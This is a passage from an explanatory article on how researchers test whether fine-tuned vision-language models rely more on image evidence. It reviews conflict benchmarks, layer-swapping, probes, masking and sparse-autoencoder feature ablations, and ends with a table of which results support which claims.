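| OmniMedVQA | 427 | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| SLAKE | 186 | 41.9% | 48.4% |
| VQA-RAD | 52 | 26.9% | 61.5% |

The question mattered more than the image on the first dataset, but the image mattered more on the third. This difference alone could make a base model tested on one dataset and a fine-tuned model tested on another seem to differ greatly in how much they rely on images.

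Some models take the opposite shortcut, relying on the picture and neglecting the words. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tested robot-control models on LIBERO, a benchmark of manipulation tasks, and found that they still performed well without instructions. The scene alone often suggested the task. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on photographs where the questions are always about the mug could learn to name the mug's colour whatever it is asked.

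### Setting image, text and prior knowledge in conflict

When the picture, the prompt and common knowledge all give the same answer, a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model used. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses samples in which the three give different answers. In one of its 300 samples, the familiar number of objects is four, the prompt implies six and the picture shows eight. The model chooses one of the three numbers, and its choice is counted as following prior knowledge, the text or the image. In a second test, the prompt implies eight and the picture shows six.

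A sample counts for a model only if the model passes two checks on it. In the first, the picture, the text and common knowledge all support the usual answer, and the model has to choose it. In the second, the model has to give the same answer to a general question without a picture, which indicates that it has the relevant prior knowledge. The 11 models passed both checks on 93.7% to 98.0% of the samples. The table shows the results for five of them.

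| Model | Followed the image | Followed the text | Followed prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.7% | 2.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9% | 39.6% | 42.5% |

Prior knowledge misled all 11 models more often than false text did. As Qwen3-VL models got larger, they followed the image more and the text less, while their reliance on prior knowledge rose and then fell.

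The design may overstate the role of prior knowledge, because the usual answer is always option A. A model that chose A every time would pass both entry checks and appear to rely entirely on what it already knew. The checks also don't test whether a model can read the unusual picture. The prompt in the first check already contains the right answer. A model that can't count eight propellers may answer four because that is the usual number, and the benchmark would count this as a preference for prior knowledge when the problem was poor vision. Shuffling the options and adding questions about the same pictures without misleading text would help with both problems.

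Lu and colleagues compared released models, but their test could also compare base models with their fine-tuned versions. For the mug, the picture could show a blue mug, the prompt could state that it is green, and the usual colour could be white. Fine-tuning can change which samples pass the entry checks, so the comparison should use only samples that pass for both models. It could also use the paper's second measure, which divides the probability among the three sources and can detect shifts too small to change the answer. In Qwen3.8-27B, the text determined 1.8% of the answers but received about 6% of the probability.

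A test set can check for one particular shortcut by including photographs where that shortcut fails. If most mugs in the training set are white, the test set should include mugs of many colours, with separate accuracy figures for white mugs and the rest. If the red mugs in the training set all stood in one kitchen, the test set should include red mugs elsewhere and mugs of other colours in that kitchen. A rise in accuracy on the photographs where the shortcut fails rules out that shortcut as the source of the gain. But it doesn't show which evidence replaced the shortcut, and Shrestha and colleagues found that training with random image regions can raise accuracy on such data as much as training with relevant ones.

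### Did training improve the image features or their use?

If the fine-tuned model passes these tests and the base model doesn't, the base model may have failed to encode the mug's colour, or it may have encoded it without using it. Both failures would produce the same answers, so distinguishing them requires examining the models' internals.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on pairs like the ostriches, with reinforcement learning and LoRA adapters in the language model. Accuracy on the examples they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. They then built hybrids by replacing layers at the end of the base model with the matching fine-tuned layers. This method copies weights, unlike the activation patching of Ciaperoni and colleagues, which copies activations from one run. Accuracy rose most when they replaced the final 14 to 20 of the 36 layers. Replacing only the middle layers raised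 it to 24.3%.

The adapters left the vision encoder unchanged, so the gain came from how the language model used the encoder's features. It is less clear which of the language model's layers account for the gain. A fine-tuned layer may work badly when it receives input from a base layer, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so a hybrid's low accuracy doesn't prove that its fine-tuned layers are unimportant.

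It is also uncertain whether the model learned to count. The training set contained 30 slightly altered copies of each picture, and the paper describes no separate set of pairs for testing, so the model may have memorised the answers to these pictures. Part of the gain could also come from the new prompt, which required the model to describe visual cues and reason in steps before answering.

Other experiments suggest that the base model often encoded the correct number without using it. Zhou and colleagues trained probes on a different set of counting photographs. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the familiar number, a probe at some intermediate layer assigned more than 50% probability to the number in the picture. They also copied the internal state of the prompt's last token from the run with the edited picture into the run with the ordinary one. This had little effect before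 about layer 21 and much more from layer 27 onwards.

The earlier layers may contribute more than their weak effect suggests, because after an early replacement the last token can still attend to the ordinary picture's image tokens in later layers. Even at the final layer, where the replacement reproduces the edited run's output, the answer moved by only 0.30 logits on average. So the edited pictures had a small effect on this model's answers wherever the researchers intervened.

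*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* distinguishes more clearly between image features and the model's use of them. It fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 4,900 questions about simple diagrams of labelled nodes joined by arrows. One run used adapters in the language model alone, and the other also used them in the vision encoder. The questions cover 11 properties, four of which show the range of results.

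| Property | Chance | Base model | Language model trained | Both parts trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a node | 12.5% | 95.5% | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Arrows leaving a node | 20.0% | 40.6% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
| Direction of an arrow | 50.0% | 53.9% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| Path through a third node | 50.0% | 55.9% | 59.1% | 68.0% |

Training only the language model raised accuracy on all 11 properties, even though the vision encoder's output did not change. Together with the nearly unchanged probe results described earlier, this suggests that the model mostly learned to use signals it already had. But for paths through a third node, most of the gain required training the vision encoder too, so better image features may also matter.

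Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with vision. Questions about an arrow's direction had the answers "forward" and "backward", and the base model may not have known which one meant an arrow from A to B. Fine-tuning would teach it that convention. A placebo model trained on the same answer words with different questions could help measure this effect. The probes detect only information that a linear classifier can extract, so they may have missed changes in how the model represents the diagrams.

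In the paper's masking experiments, the researchers took internal states of the base model from which a probe could read the answer and replaced them with an uninformative average. As a control, they replaced states at random positions. For node shape, masking at the vision encoder's last tested layer reduced accuracy by 55.7 points more than the control did. For arrow direction, the test was uninformative because the base model was already close to chance. Repeating the arrow-direction test on the fine-tuned model, which reached 70.8% on that task, could show whether it now depends on the signals the probes had found.

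Earlier evidence from VinVL is mixed. Cafagna and colleagues trained probes to identify the type of scene from the model's internal states before and after fine-tuning. The probes' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.92 to 0.99 when common scenes counted for more, and from 0.67 to 0.96 when every type of scene counted equally. The original model already encoded common scenes well, but rarer ones such as restaurants became much easier to identify after fine-tuning.

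### Tracing changes in individual features

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, looked for features that changed when a language model learned to work with images. Their model, LLaVA-More, joins a CLIP vision encoder to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They took dictionaries made for the original language model and trained them further on LLaVA-More's activity. Comparing a feature's direction before and after this further training, a form of model diffing, shows how much the feature has rotated.

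The researchers kept features that had rotated strongly and were active on visual questions, about 5% of the total. From these, they selected features that were more active for questions about positions and stayed active when a neutral request to describe object positions replaced the question. They then removed one feature at a time. If $v$ is the feature's direction, with length 1, and $y$ is the model's internal state at a text token, the new state is

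$$y - (y^\top v)\,v$$

Removing a feature associated with "above" lowered accuracy on matching spatial questions by 15.5 points and on general yes/no questions by 0.1. Removing random features from the same layer lowered spatial accuracy by 0.9 points. Removing any one of the six features in the paper's main results lowered accuracy by 8.0 to 15.5 points on spatial questions and by less than 1 point on general ones. These six caused the largest drops, and the researchers tested each on the relation it responded to most, so a typical changed feature probably matters less.

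The experiment shows that the model needs these directions to answer spatial questions, but not that it uses them to read positions from the picture. The researchers removed them only at text tokens, where they might help the model process the word "above". The check with neutral requests makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because those requests also mention positions.

Fine-tuning may also not have produced the rotation. The dictionaries changed partly because they were trained further on a new kind of data. Naghashyar and colleagues could test this by training the dictionaries on the original language model's activity for the same questions. They acknowledge that causality needs more work and that they studied only one model. They also started from a language model that couldn't process images, so the results describe how a model first acquires vision, not how an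 existing vision-language model adapts to a new task.

### Matching results to claims

The table lists the strongest claim each pattern of results would support for the mug, ordered from weakest to strongest. The comparisons need enough photographs to give narrow confidence intervals, because a small sample could easily miss a real change.

| Result of comparing the base and fine-tuned models | Strongest claim it supports |
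|---|---|
| The heatmaps differ, but nobody has changed the input | The attribution moved |
| Covering the mug costs both models the same, after subtracting the control | The attribution moved, with no detectable change in reliance on the mug |
| Covering the mug and covering the control area both cost the fine-tuned model more, by the same amount | The model became more sensitive to masks |
| Accuracy rises although the vision encoder stayed frozen | Later parts of the model changed how they produce answers, perhaps without better grounding |
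| Covering the mug costs the fine-tuned model more, after subtracting the control, but repainting it has no more effect than before | The model relies more on the mug region, but not on its colour |
| Repainting the mug moves the fine-tuned model's answer further towards the new colour, and repainting the lamp does not | The model relies more on the mug's colour |
| The answer also follows whichever object the question names, and the image prevails more often over false text and the usual colour | The model relies more on the right evidence |
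| All of this holds on new photographs where the shortcut fails, with higher accuracy, for several training seeds and not after placebo fine-tuning | Fine-tuning taught the model to use the right evidence correctly for this kind of question |
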